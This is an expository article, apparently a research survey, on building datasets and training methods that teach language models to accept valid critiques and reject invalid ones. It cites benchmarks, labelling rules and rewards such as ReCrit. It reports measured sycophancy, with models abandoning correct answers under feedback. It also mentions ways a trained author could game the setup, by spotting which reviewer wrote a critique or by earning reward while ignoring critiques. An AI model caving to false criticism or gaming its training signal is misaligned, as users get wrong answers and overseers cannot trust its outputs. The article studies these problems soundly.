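It is safer to take every critique from the uninformed reviewer and use the informed one only to help with the labels. If the valid critiques came from the informed reviewer and the invalid ones from the uninformed reviewer, the author could learn to recognise which reviewer wrote each critique. In the study's online-shopping tasks, the instructions forbade the informed reviewer to use words such as "gold" or "target" and required it to justify its objections from what the agent could see.

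The model that wrote the answers can also criticise them. Wang and colleagues show a model misjudging two of its own answers to one problem, which asks how many ways there are to pair one of four bowls with one of four glasses. It approved the wrong answer, 1, and rejected the right answer, 16, by objecting to an assumption the solution had never made, that the colours must match.

A model that checks its own work doesn't necessarily make many more false objections than another critic. *ACT as Human* (2025) compared critics that look for errors in image labels. Among about 50,000 images, GPT-4o flagged 2,805 correct labels when it checked its own work, and the best other critic flagged 2,692. Among about 8,000 car images, the counts were 594 and 514.

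### A weak critic and a strong author

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tests sampling critiques from a smaller model, both with and without training. In the tests without training, a strong model answers a question, a weaker one criticises the answer, and the strong model revises its answer. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly in one attempt and the share answered correctly in at least one of 16 attempts.

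| Test | Strong model alone, 1 attempt | With weak critic, 1 attempt | Strong model alone, 16 attempts | With weak critic, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The critic solved only 40% of the competition problems in one attempt, yet a model that solved 72% improved slightly after receiving its critiques. The researchers didn't test revision without a critique, so some of the gain may come from having a second try.

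They also tested harmful critiques. Where they could find a critique that had turned a right answer wrong, they attached it to the strong model's other answers to the same question. On GPQA Diamond with four attempts, accuracy was 68.2% with harmful critiques, 74.7% for the strong model alone, and 80.3% with critiques that had repaired a wrong answer. On IFEval, the strong model scored 81.6% with harmful critiques and only 72.3% alone. The IFEval result supports the suspicion that a second try helps, although some questions may have had no harmful critique to choose.

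For training, the strong model writes eight answers to each question. These answers are *on-policy*, meaning they come from the model being trained and contain the mistakes it currently makes. The weak model criticises each answer, and the filter removes critiques that are unhelpful or lead to a wrong revision.

The training then compares two copies of the strong model as they read the original answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The teacher copy is frozen and sees the critique, while the student copy doesn't see it. Training adjusts the student so that its predictions for each next token move toward the teacher's. The loss is

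$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y,f)\in S}\;\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\Big)$$

where *S* is the set of kept examples, *x* the question, *y* the answer and *f* the critique. KL measures how far the student's predictions, $\pi_\theta$, are from those of the frozen teacher, $\pi_{\bar\theta}$. After each round, the updated model writes new answers and the critic writes new critiques.

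On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there until the end of training. On science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after the sixth round of training but fell back to 39.3% by the tenth. The share of science questions with at least one right answer in eight attempts was highest in the last round, at 76.9%, up from 70.2% at the start. The reported gains on science questions therefore come from two different versions of the model, each chosen by its score on the same 121 questions used to report the result.

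This method never gives the student a critique, so the student learns to answer better by itself but doesn't learn to judge critiques.

A mixed set would keep the misleading critiques that the filter removes. If the weak critic says that a correct answer of 65 km/h should be 70 and the strong model changes its answer, the builder would label the critique invalid and train the author to keep 65. The set would also keep false objections that the strong model resisted, and approvals that left a wrong answer in place. The builder still has to check what each critique claims, because a model can also spoil a right answer while acting on a valid critique.

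### How often critics object to right answers

To plan a collection, a builder needs to know what share of correct answers the critics will wrongly object to. This share is hard to measure in ordinary use. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a deployed system of critics that handled 522 sessions, but its developers couldn't count how often the critics rejected valid work, because they had no labels for it.

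Measured rates of unprompted invalid critiques vary widely. *RPCBench* (2026) tested whether 11 models notice false premises in requests for recommendations. The models wrongly criticised only 24 of 4,400 sound requests, or 0.55%, but missed about half of the faulty ones. They were judging users' requests rather than model answers, but the result shows how rare false objections can be.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found far higher rates. They asked five models whether a program did what a written description of the task required. The table shows how often the models rejected correct programs from one benchmark, HumanEval.

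| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

A critique set needs reasons, so the last two columns matter most. Asking for a repair whenever the verdict is "no" doesn't tell the critic to err, yet it made every model reject more correct programs than asking for a verdict alone. It also made GPT-4o stop accepting faulty programs on this benchmark. A critic prompted this way produces many invalid objections and hardly any invalid approvals.

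Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the false objections by their main complaint. Almost half (48%) claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. Another 14% added a requirement that wasn't in the description, as a critic of the train answer would by demanding metres per second. Mistaken claims about boundary cases made up 13%, and misreadings of the description 12%. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), the most common cause of false objections was hallucination (33%), in which models criticised statements that weren't in the code or overlooked features that were in it.

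That study also found a few objections that seemed false but were true, because the program was wrong and the tests had missed the error. In mathematics, an objection can likewise be valid even when the final answer is right. If an author correctly answers 65 km/h, but gets there by taking the midpoint, 70, and subtracting 5 "because the slow leg was longer", an objection to that step is valid. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examined right answers to 32 questions on which a baseline model had only ever reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. GPT-5 used faulty reasoning in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini did in 12 of its 25.

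*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve newer systems as reviewers of 30 recent scientific papers with no inserted errors. It checked each objection, since published papers can contain real mistakes. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly false. This is a share of objections, not papers, so it doesn't directly give the yield of invalid critiques per paper. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to 15 machine-learning papers, of which 12 were false, or less than one per paper. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often. Among the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of objections to general issues.

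### How many answers the builder needs

Let *K* be the number of invalid objections wanted, *a* the share of the author's answers that are right, and *f* the share of right answers to which the critic wrongly objects. With one critique per answer, the number of answers to review is

$$N=\frac{K}{a\times f}$$

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a builder wants 5,000 invalid objections, the author is right 75% of the time, and the critic wrongly objects to 8% of correct answers. The critic must review 5,000/0.08 = 62,500 correct answers, or about 83,300 answers in all. A stronger critic that wrongly objects to only 2% of correct answers would have to review four times as many.

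| | Weaker critic | Stronger critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly objects to right answers | 8% | 2% |
| Objects to wrong answers | 70% | 90% |
| Right answers needed | 62,500 | 250,000 |
| All answers needed | 83,333 | 333,333 |
| Invalid objections collected | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Valid objections collected | 14,583 | 75,000 |
| Wrong answers approved | 6,250 | 8,333 |

The stronger critic also produces a smaller share of invalid objections. It makes fifteen valid objections for every invalid one, while the weaker critic makes about three. Someone who wants equal numbers of each in the training set would have to discard most of the valid objections or get more invalid ones elsewhere.

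If critics object to 0.55% of right answers, the rate *RPCBench* measured, collecting 5,000 invalid objections would take about 909,000 right answers. At the 58.5% rate that Jin and Chen measured for GPT-4o with explanations, it would take fewer than 8,600. The choice of task, critic and prompt can therefore change the number of right answers needed about a hundredfold.

Asking for several critiques of each answer reduces the number of answers needed. With eight critiques each and the same 8% rate, 7,813 correct answers would yield about 5,000 invalid objections. But a critic that misunderstands an answer once will often misunderstand it again in the same way, so those 5,000 objections may contain far fewer distinct mistakes.

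## How is each critique labelled valid or invalid?

A dataset builder can label a critique by whether its writer meant it to be valid, whether its verdict matches the answer key, whether the model that wrote the original answer gets its next answer right, or whether a judge model or a person believes the critique's claims. These rules often give the same label, but when they differ, the choice of rule determines which critiques the answering model learns to accept.

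One critique of an answer to the train problem is hard to label under several of the rules. The answer given is 70 km/h, and the critic replies, "70 is wrong, because the first leg was at 50 km/h." The answer is wrong, but the train covered the first leg's 180 km in 3 hours, so its speed on that leg was 60 km/h. The critique is invalid because it gives a false reason for its correct verdict.

### Labels that come with the text

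When a dataset builder writes an invalid critique on purpose, the label records that intention and needs no separate judgement. The label is wrong whenever the text doesn't match the intention, for example when the critic concedes the point or an inserted detail happens to be true.

Labels of this kind are also riskier for valid critiques than for invalid ones. Suppose a builder changes one detail in a critique and puts both versions in the set. If the original contained an unnoticed mistake, the altered version is still invalid, so its label is correct. But the original is wrongly labelled valid, and a model trained on the set learns to accept the mistake.

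Sampled critiques come without a label, so the builder has to use another rule for them.

### Does the verdict match the answer key?

The cheapest rule compares the critic's verdict with the reference answer. The critique that blames a 50 km/h leg passes, because 70 is wrong.

In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) checked how well this rule tracks quality by having people rate critiques from a benchmark that scores critics only on their verdicts.

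| | Verdict correct | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

In this sample, 78% of the critiques with a wrong verdict were of high quality, compared with 68% of those with a correct one, so you could tell almost nothing about a critique's quality from its verdict. This may be because a critic can find a real mistake in the working and wrongly conclude that the final answer must be wrong too.

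These figures don't give the error rate of a validity label. Tang and colleagues also require a high-quality critique to be clear and constructive, so some low-quality critiques may have been true but useless.

### Does the revision succeed?

Tang and colleagues conclude that we should judge a critique by the correction it leads to. There is no reference text for a good critique, but there is a reference answer for the question, and people want critiques in order to get better answers. In their benchmark, a model criticises a solution and writes a corrected one. The critique counts as good if the corrected solution reaches the reference answer.

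A builder could label critiques the same way, by showing each one to the author and calling it valid if the revised answer is right, but this can label a false critique as valid. If the author uses the critic's wrong speed of 50 km/h for the first leg and still averages the two speeds, it computes (50 + 80)/2 = 65. That is the right answer because the two mistakes cancel out, so the false critique passes both tests.

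Labelling critiques by outcome also marks valid ones as invalid when the model that wrote the answer can't or won't use them. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models revise over several attempts. In one programming task, the description left out the name of a function that the tests called. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3 Coder Flash both chose the wrong name, and both received a test report containing the right one. Sonnet renamed its function and passed. Qwen failed all five attempts, and its second, third and fifth were identical to its first. Labelling by outcome would mark the same feedback as valid for Sonnet and invalid for Qwen.

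Across the coding tasks, 48% of Qwen's revisions repeated the previous attempt exactly. Yen and colleagues also found revisions that followed all the feedback but still failed because they broke something that had worked before.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* combines the outcome with a second check. For a question *x*, a first answer *y*, a critique *f* and a revised answer *ŷ*, the filter is

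$$h = r_{\text{out}}(x,\hat{y}) \times r_{\text{rub}}(x,y,f)$$

The first factor is 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the critique is relevant and useful for revising under a rubric, and 0 otherwise. The filter multiplies the two, so a critique stays in the set only if it passes both checks. This removes irrelevant critiques followed by a revision that is correct by luck, as well as sensible critiques followed by a failed revision.

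*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* justifies the rubric by pointing out that a correct revision can follow a critique that is vague, irrelevant or not the cause of the improvement.

The filter gives a score of 0 to false critiques, true critiques that the author failed to use, and remarks too vague to be true or false, so its scores are not validity labels. Using the discarded critiques as the invalid part of a mixed set would train the author to reject some good criticism.

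A critique can also score 1 and still be false. The remark about 50 km/h is relevant and led to the right answer, so a judge that doesn't divide 180 by 3 might well approve it. The paper reports no training run with either check removed, so we don't know how much the rubric contributes.

### How much did the critique change?

A model writing a critique might have reached the right answer without it, so a correct revision alone is weak evidence that the critique is valid. In Tang and colleagues' tests, for example, half of the solutions given to models were already right, so the baseline was 50%. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4o's corrected solutions were right 82.1% of the time, an apparent gain of 32 points. But GPT-4o did better, at 92.4%, when it answered the questions without a solution to criticise.

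GPT-4o averaged 55.1% across all eight question sets after criticising someone else's solution and 58.6% when solving the problems by itself. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 65.6% after criticising and 59.3% by itself, so criticising may have helped it. Tang and colleagues knew that a model could skip the critique and solve the problem afresh, so they adjusted their prompt and added a check to discourage this.

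To isolate the effect of a critique, the builder has the author revise the same first answer under two conditions. In one, the author sees the critique. In the other, it gets only an instruction to check its work and revise if necessary. The effect is the difference between the two success rates:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{correct after the critique}) - P(\text{correct after revision without it})$$

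Here is an invented count for the train problem, with 20 revisions in each condition.

| First answer | Critique | Right with critique | Right without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | "The legs lasted different times." | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 | +0.35 |
| 70 | "Check the units." | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0 |
| 65 | "The midpoint of the speeds is 70." | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | −0.30 |

The last critique is false and harmful, but the author rejects it in 13 of 20 revisions. A builder who judged it only by the outcome of a single revision would therefore have a 65% chance of labelling it valid. The same method would have a 55% chance of labelling the advice about units valid, because of a correction that the advice did not cause.

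The disadvantage is that this method needs many revisions. With 20 revisions per condition, chance alone can easily produce a difference of 0.15. To distinguish an effect of 0.10 from zero with reasonable confidence, the builder needs about 190 revisions per condition, which is far too many to generate for every critique in a large set. It makes more sense to pool critiques and measure the effect of a critic or a type of critique.

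Yen and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind with five models on tasks graded against a list of requirements. They measured how many of the requirements missed in each model's first attempt its best later attempt fixed. Models told only that they had failed fixed 34.4%. They fixed 36.8% with critiques from a critic that hadn't seen the list, and 73.8% with critiques from one that had. The uninformed critic's text therefore added only about 2 percentage points. If the researchers had counted only successful repairs, they would have credited that critic with fixing more than a third of the missed requirements.

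*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* comes closest to such a comparison in a test that used one critique, picked at random from a batch of attempts at a question, for every answer in the batch. On IFEval with 16 attempts, accuracy was 88.5% with the shared critique, 90.8% when each answer had its own critique, and 77.8% for the strong model alone. Most of the gain remained even though nearly all the answers had a critique of some other answer. Some of those critiques may still have applied, because the answers were to the same question.

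Even a perfectly measured effect shows only how much a critique helped, and false critiques can help. A critic that has seen the grading list can improve the result by revealing what is on it. For example, the false critique "70 is wrong because the first leg was at 50 km/h, and the answer is 65" would have a large positive effect on most authors. The effect can't identify valid approvals either. If the author was going to keep 65 anyway, a correct explanation of why 65 is right scores zero.

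### Is each claim true?

Catching the false reason about the first leg requires checking the reason itself. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called MetaCritique. GPT-4 splits a critique into atomic claims, the smallest statements that make sense by themselves, and judges whether each one is true. The share of true claims is the critique's *precision*. The train critique splits into "70 is wrong", which is true, and "the first leg was at 50 km/h", which is false, so its precision is one half.

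MetaCritique also computes *recall*, the share of a reference critique's points that the critique covers. Recall measures how thorough a critic is, but a critique can miss most of the problems in an answer and still be valid. A validity label therefore depends on whether precision is below 1.

Sun and colleagues compared several judges' labels with those that two postgraduate students had assigned and a third had reviewed. The table shows the share of claims that each judge classified correctly.

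| Judge | Claims in human-written critiques | Claims in model-written critiques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with a reference answer it wrote beforehand | 89.1% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4, answering and judging in one step | 86.4% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.9% | 77.3% |
| WizardLM 70B, the best open model | 79.8% | 72.3% |
| Another postgraduate student, on a sample of 100 claims | 90.0% | 86.0% |

Newer models probably judge better than these, but the gap between the first two rows may be more durable. It suggests that a judge should work out its own answer, or get the answer key, before it evaluates someone else's argument. A judge that reads a persuasive false critique first can be misled by it, much like the author that the training is supposed to help.

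Small error rates on individual claims add up over a whole critique. The model-written critiques in this dataset contained about eight claims on average. If a judge had an independent 12% chance of wrongly rejecting each true claim, a critique with eight claims, all true, would pass only 0.88<sup>8</sup>, or about 36%, of the time. A builder who calls a critique invalid when any claim fails would then mislabel most of the long valid ones, and the author could learn that length is a sign of a bad critique. As a precaution, the builder can have the judge recheck any claim it rejects, or check only the claims that the verdict or the proposed repair depends on.

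### Labels for partly valid critiques

*Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* sorts critique claims into seven classes that reflect how much a false claim matters, not only whether it is false. In its pipeline, MultiCritique, four models criticise the same response, and each lists the flaws it finds as separate points. GPT-4 then reads all four lists and assigns every point to one of the classes below. The weights come from human annotators, and the examples are invented.

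| Class | Meaning | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Accurate and helpful | 0 | Of 70: "The legs lasted different times, so divide 260 km by 4 hours." |
| E1 | Objects to something correct | 5 | Of 65: "You should not divide by the total time." |
| E2 | Real flaw, wrong category | 2 | Of 70: "Averaging the two speeds is a formatting problem." |
| E3 | Real flaw, wrong severity | 1 | Of 70: "Averaging the two speeds is a minor slip." |
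| E4 | Inaccurate description of the flaw | 4 | Of 70: "It is wrong because the first leg was at 50 km/h." |
| E5 | Suggestion that is unreasonable or adds an error | 4 | Of 70: "Weight each speed by the distance covered at it." |
| E6 | Reasonable suggestion that may not improve the answer | 1 | Of 70: "Set out the two speeds in a table." |

For a mixed critique set, the classes are more useful than the weights because they suggest different responses. The author should reject an E1 point outright. It should accept the objection in an E5 point but reject the repair. For an E4 point, it should agree that the answer is wrong but correct the reason. E6 points are valid because they contain nothing false, though they aren't very useful. E2 and E3 points are, strictly speaking, invalid, but a builder would probably still want the author to fix the flaw.

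MultiCritique adds up the weights of all the points in a critique and uses the totals to compare critiques. These totals would make poor validity labels. Five points that identify real flaws but misjudge their severity weigh as much as one point that objects to something correct, and a critique that makes more points has more chances to add to its total. A cutoff on the total would therefore tend to label long critiques invalid, regardless of their content.

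Yen and colleagues use a simpler scheme, in which Claude Opus 5.5 lists each change requested in the feedback and labels it valid, interpretive, unclear or invalid. Their example of an invalid request is a test that contradicts the task. On the train problem, a request to count the invented half-hour stop would be invalid. A request to show more working could be interpretive, because its validity depends on what you think the question requires. "Fix the middle part" would be unclear.

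The two middle labels let a builder leave out requests that would otherwise have to be labelled valid or invalid. They also guard against trusting feedback just because of its source. Yen and colleagues excluded 131 of 1,035 revisions because the feedback contained no valid request, although all of it came from tests, graders or a critic that had seen the grading list.

The reliability of the four labels is less clear. Claude Sonnet annotated 165 of the revisions separately, and the two models agreed on how fully a revision addressed the feedback 80% of the time (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Yen and colleagues report no agreement figure for the validity of the requests.

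### Checking a judge against revisions

MultiCritique tested GPT-4's classifications a second way, because they could be wrong and GPT-4 was also one of the four critics being assessed. It paired critiques of the same response whose total weights differed by more than 5. Four small models then each revised the response eight times with each critique, which gave 32 revisions per critique. A reward model trained to score the quality of responses rated the revisions, except in mathematics, where MultiCritique compared the final answers with the key. A pair stayed in the dataset only if the supposedly better critique also led to better revisions on average.

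This method is similar to the effect comparison but takes fewer resources. Both critiques in a pair give the revising models a second try at the same response, so the benefit of the second try cancels out. Using four different models also makes the result depend less on the tendencies of any one model.

The researchers then used the pairs to improve a critic with reinforcement learning, and tested what happened without the filter. GPT-4 rated the critic's text from 1 to 10.

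| Training | Rating of the critiques |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.71 |
| Reinforcement learning, filtered pairs | 6.07 |
| Reinforcement learning, unfiltered pairs | 4.84 |

Training on the judge's labels alone made the critic worse than it was before the training. But the filter made almost no difference to how well the critic's quality scores matched people's (63.3 with it and 63.1 without). The experiment compares critics, so it doesn't measure how much label errors would harm an author that learns which critiques to accept. Still, it's a good reason not to rely on a single judge model when a second check is feasible.

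### What do people say?

People can label critiques when there is no answer key, but their work is expensive. *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* puts the cost of its pipeline at $0.29 per critique and cites about $8 for one written by a person.

Mun and colleagues used existing human judgements, taken from the replies that researchers often write to reviewers' comments on their conference papers. They used GPT-4.1 to label these exchanges for about 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One label records whether the paper's writers agreed with a comment or rebutted it. The other records what they promised to do, such as revise the paper, leave the point for future work, or do nothing. Keeping the two labels separate is sensible, since a comment can be true without calling for a change.

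When people checked the validity labels, 93.6% were accurate. This figure measures how well the labels match the replies to reviewers, but the replies may be wrong. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, the customs of the field and the incentives of the review process affect what people write. Someone who wants a paper accepted has a good reason to thank the reviewer for a mistaken comment and promise to act on it. The training set would then label the comment valid because the author had conceded.

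Two members of the team labelled 111 comments and agreed on 87.4% of them, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.000. Because one label was far more common than the other, Mun and colleagues prefer another statistic, PABAK, which treats chance agreement as one half and comes out at 0.748. But with only two labels, these numbers are possible only if one annotator gave all 111 comments the same label. The check therefore can't show whether the annotators could pick out invalid comments, which a mixed set needs.

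When nobody has replied to a comment, a model can be used to predict the reply. Mun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to do this from the paper and the comment. Its validity predictions had an F1 score of 0.753 on 1,000 comments. F1 is an average of precision (the share of comments labelled valid that were valid) and recall (the share of valid comments that were labelled valid). If the score refers to the valid class, labelling every comment valid would score the same if about 60% of them were valid. The predictor was also trained only on human comments, and the researchers worried that it would miss mistakes peculiar to models, so they had another model screen for quality first.

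In a small study, thirteen researchers, most of them doctoral students, judged model-written comments on their own papers. With no reviewer to please, they were under less pressure to be polite. They considered 72.3% of Gemini 3 Flash's comments valid, but only 41.5% of those from Qwen3-8B without extra training. They rejected between 4.6% and 24.2% of each model's comments because the paper already contained what the comment asked for, compared with 1.3% of human reviewers' comments. These rejections are unusually safe to use as invalid labels, since the dataset's builder can check the paper for the passage.

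## What is the author trained to do with each critique?

Once a critique has a label, the builder must decide which responses to encourage. The builder can write a response for the author to imitate, show the author a better and a worse response, or let the author respond freely and score the result. The table shows all three methods for the train problem, with the scores that ReCrit, the reinforcement-learning system for science questions, would give.

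| Training signal | Invalid critique of 65 | Valid critique of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Written target | "The midpoint is right only for legs of equal duration. 260/4 is 65 km/h, so I'm keeping 65." | "You're right, the legs lasted different times. 260/4 is 65 km/h, so I'm changing my answer to 65." |
| Preferred and rejected response | Preferred: keeps 65 and explains why. Rejected: accepts the midpoint and changes to 70. | Preferred: changes to 65 and explains why. Rejected: defends 70. |
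| Reward | +0.6 for keeping 65, −1.0 for changing to a wrong answer | +1.0 for changing to 65, −0.1 for any wrong answer |

### Imitating a written response

In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) used two templates to write the target responses. In both, the user replies to the model's answer with some version of "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If the answer was right, the model is trained to explain it and stand by it. If it was wrong, the model is trained to explain the right answer and apologise for the mistake. Another model, Qwen-72B, wrote the explanations.

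After training on these targets, Llama-2-13B kept 84.1% of its right answers when challenged, up from 18.9%. But its accuracy after the challenge rose only from 30.3% to 32.1%, partly because the accuracy of its first answers fell from 49.0% to 34.3%. The published figures also imply that the model corrected about 41% of its wrong answers before training and only about 5% afterwards, even though the targets included revisions of wrong answers.

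This looks like over-resistance. The challenge includes no reasons, so the model can respond correctly only if it can tell whether its answer was right. When it can't, it can easily learn the habit of keeping its answer.

Chen and colleagues got better results from the same data by training only 64 of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They chose the heads that most affected whether the model gave in when challenged. After this training, the model got 47.0% of its first answers right and 47.6% right after the challenge, but the implied repair rate was still only about 13%.

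### Which words the author learns to produce

In training on written targets, the author learns to predict each next token of the target. For a question *x*, a first answer *a*, a critique *c* and a target *y*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,a,c,y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the author's predictions. The critique influences these predictions, but the sum covers only the tokens of the target, so the author gets no credit for being able to write the critique itself. If the builder summed over the whole record instead, the author would also learn to produce sentences such as "the average of two speeds lies halfway between them". Cen and colleagues trained a model to write critiques like their damaged ones, and it ended up slightly worse than chance at choosing captions.

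The loss should also exclude wrong first answers. In the record with the valid critique, the author's earlier answer is "70 km/h". If the loss covers that text, the author learns to give the wrong answer on its first try. This could explain why Llama-2-13B's first answers got worse, but Chen and colleagues didn't test the cause. Qwen-14B's first answers improved slightly after training on the same data, from 56.7% right to 57.3%, though it trained at a tenth of the learning rate.

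It is less clear how much harm a few wrong targets do. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, of which between 10% and 90% were correct. In the abstract, they say that 10% to 25% incorrect data dramatically degrades performance in the domain, but in the results section they call the effect of the same amounts insignificant. They consistently report that models did badly when most of the data was wrong.

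The experiment also has no model fine-tuned entirely on correct data. Ouyang and colleagues use the original GPT-4o as their 100% point, so the fine-tuning itself may be the cause when a model trained on 90% correct data falls short of it. The errors were also in answers, not critiques. Someone building a critique set doesn't need to know the exact threshold, though, because leaving critiques and first answers out of the loss has no drawback.

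### Preferring one response to another

With preference pairs, mistaken text can safely appear in a response, because the author learns to avoid it. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid s)}\right]\right)$$

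Here *s* is the question, first answer and critique together, $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ is the rejected one. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the author from before this stage, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the author close to the reference model. The loss falls as the author's probability of the preferred response, relative to the rejected one, increases compared with the reference model's.

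The training set needs both pairs in which the preferred response revises the answer and pairs in which it keeps it. Persuasion-Balanced Training, a method for teaching models when to be persuaded, uses both kinds.

### Rewarding the change between two answers

A reward doesn't require anyone to write a response. In ReCrit, the author answers a question, receives feedback whose tone the system picks at random, and answers again. A judge marks both answers right or wrong, and the reward depends on how the two marks compare:

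$$R = 1.0\,[\text{wrong}\to\text{right}] + 0.6\,[\text{right}\to\text{right}] - 1.0\,[\text{right}\to\text{wrong}] - 0.1\,[\text{wrong}\to\text{wrong}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its transition occurred and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues call the four transitions correction, robustness, sycophancy and boundary, in that order. They give the largest weights to correction and sycophancy because these show whether the feedback helped or hurt. Keeping a right answer earns a smaller reward because it is less informative than repairing a wrong one. The penalty for staying wrong is small because the question may be too hard for the model.

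The reward formula doesn't include the critique, so this training needs an answer key but no labels for whether critiques are valid. An author can therefore earn the full reward by solving the question again and ignoring the critique.

Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models and tested them on multiple-choice and other closed questions in chemistry, biomedicine and earth science. The table shows each model's results before and after ReCrit as shares of all questions.

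| Model and subject | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, chemistry | 53.0% → 61.0% | 1.0% → 16.5% | 1.5% → 6.0% |
| 4B, biomedicine | 23.8% → 35.5% | 0% → 18.0% | 1.2% → 7.0% |
| 4B, earth science | 37.6% → 58.0% | 0% → 22.8% | 1.6% → 3.6% |
| 9B, chemistry | 60.0% → 69.5% | 3.0% → 12.5% | 2.5% → 4.5% |
| 9B, biomedicine | 31.4% → 41.3% | 1.7% → 14.5% | 2.3% → 5.2% |
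| 9B, earth science | 44.8% → 56.0% | 3.6% → 13.6% | 3.2% → 4.0% |

Average accuracy after feedback rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for the smaller model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for the larger one. But both models abandoned more right answers in every subject, the behaviour the reward penalises most heavily. Accuracy rose only because corrections of wrong answers increased by more.

This is partly because a separate model of the same size, rather than the trained author, chooses the final answer. It sees the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks one. Xu and colleagues added the parts of their system one at a time for the larger model, so the effect of this step can be seen separately.

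| System, averaged over the three subjects | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.4% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 45.0% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Reward for the four transitions | 50.1% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| With the chosen weights | 51.2% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| With more weight on the response to feedback | 53.0% | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| With a separate model picking the final answer | 55.6% | 13.5% | 4.6% |

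The fifth row is the best measure of the author itself. The author's accuracy there is 53.0%, and it abandons right answers one percentage point less often than the untrained model. With roughly 200 questions per subject, that difference is about two questions in each, so it is weak evidence that the reward made the author harder to mislead. The increase in corrections is much larger.

The jump between the second and third rows is puzzling. If all four weights are 1, the formula gives +1 for every right second answer and −1 for every wrong one, which is the same as rewarding the final answer. If the third row used equal weights, its advantage must come from some difference between the two runs other than sorting outcomes into four transitions.

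Xu and colleagues also compared ReCrit with ordinary fine-tuning on written answers, which reached only 39.1% for the smaller model. But those training examples contained no critiques, so the comparison doesn't show that training with a reward works better than training on written responses to critiques.

### Weights and the mix of records

Changing the weights in a reward is similar to changing which records are in the set. Let *q* be the share of first answers that are right, *k* the chance that the author keeps a right answer, and *r* the chance that it repairs a wrong one. The average ReCrit reward is then

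$$\mathbb{E}[R]=1.6\,q\,k+1.1\,(1-q)\,r-\text{constant}$$

The 1.6 is the difference between keeping a right answer (+0.6) and losing it (−1.0), and the 1.1 is the difference between correcting a wrong answer (+1.0) and leaving it wrong (−0.1). The constant depends on *q* but not on how the author responds.

Suppose half of the first answers are right. The author then gains 0.8*k* from keeping right answers and 0.55*r* from repairing wrong ones. A plain reward of 1 for each right second answer would give keeping and repairing the same relative weight if about 59% of the first answers were right. If every critique in a set is an objection, and is labelled by whether its verdict is correct, then every critique of a right first answer is invalid. ReCrit's weights would therefore shift the balance as much as raising the share of invalid critiques in such a set from 50% to 59%.

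Additional records bring new mistakes to learn from, which a larger weight can't provide. ReCrit's reward processing also weakens the effect of the weights. ReCrit builds on GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several attempts at each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and usually divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. With both steps, rewards of 0.6 and −1.0 become the same numbers as rewards of 1 and 0 if every first answer in the group was right. The weights then matter only in groups with both right and wrong first answers.

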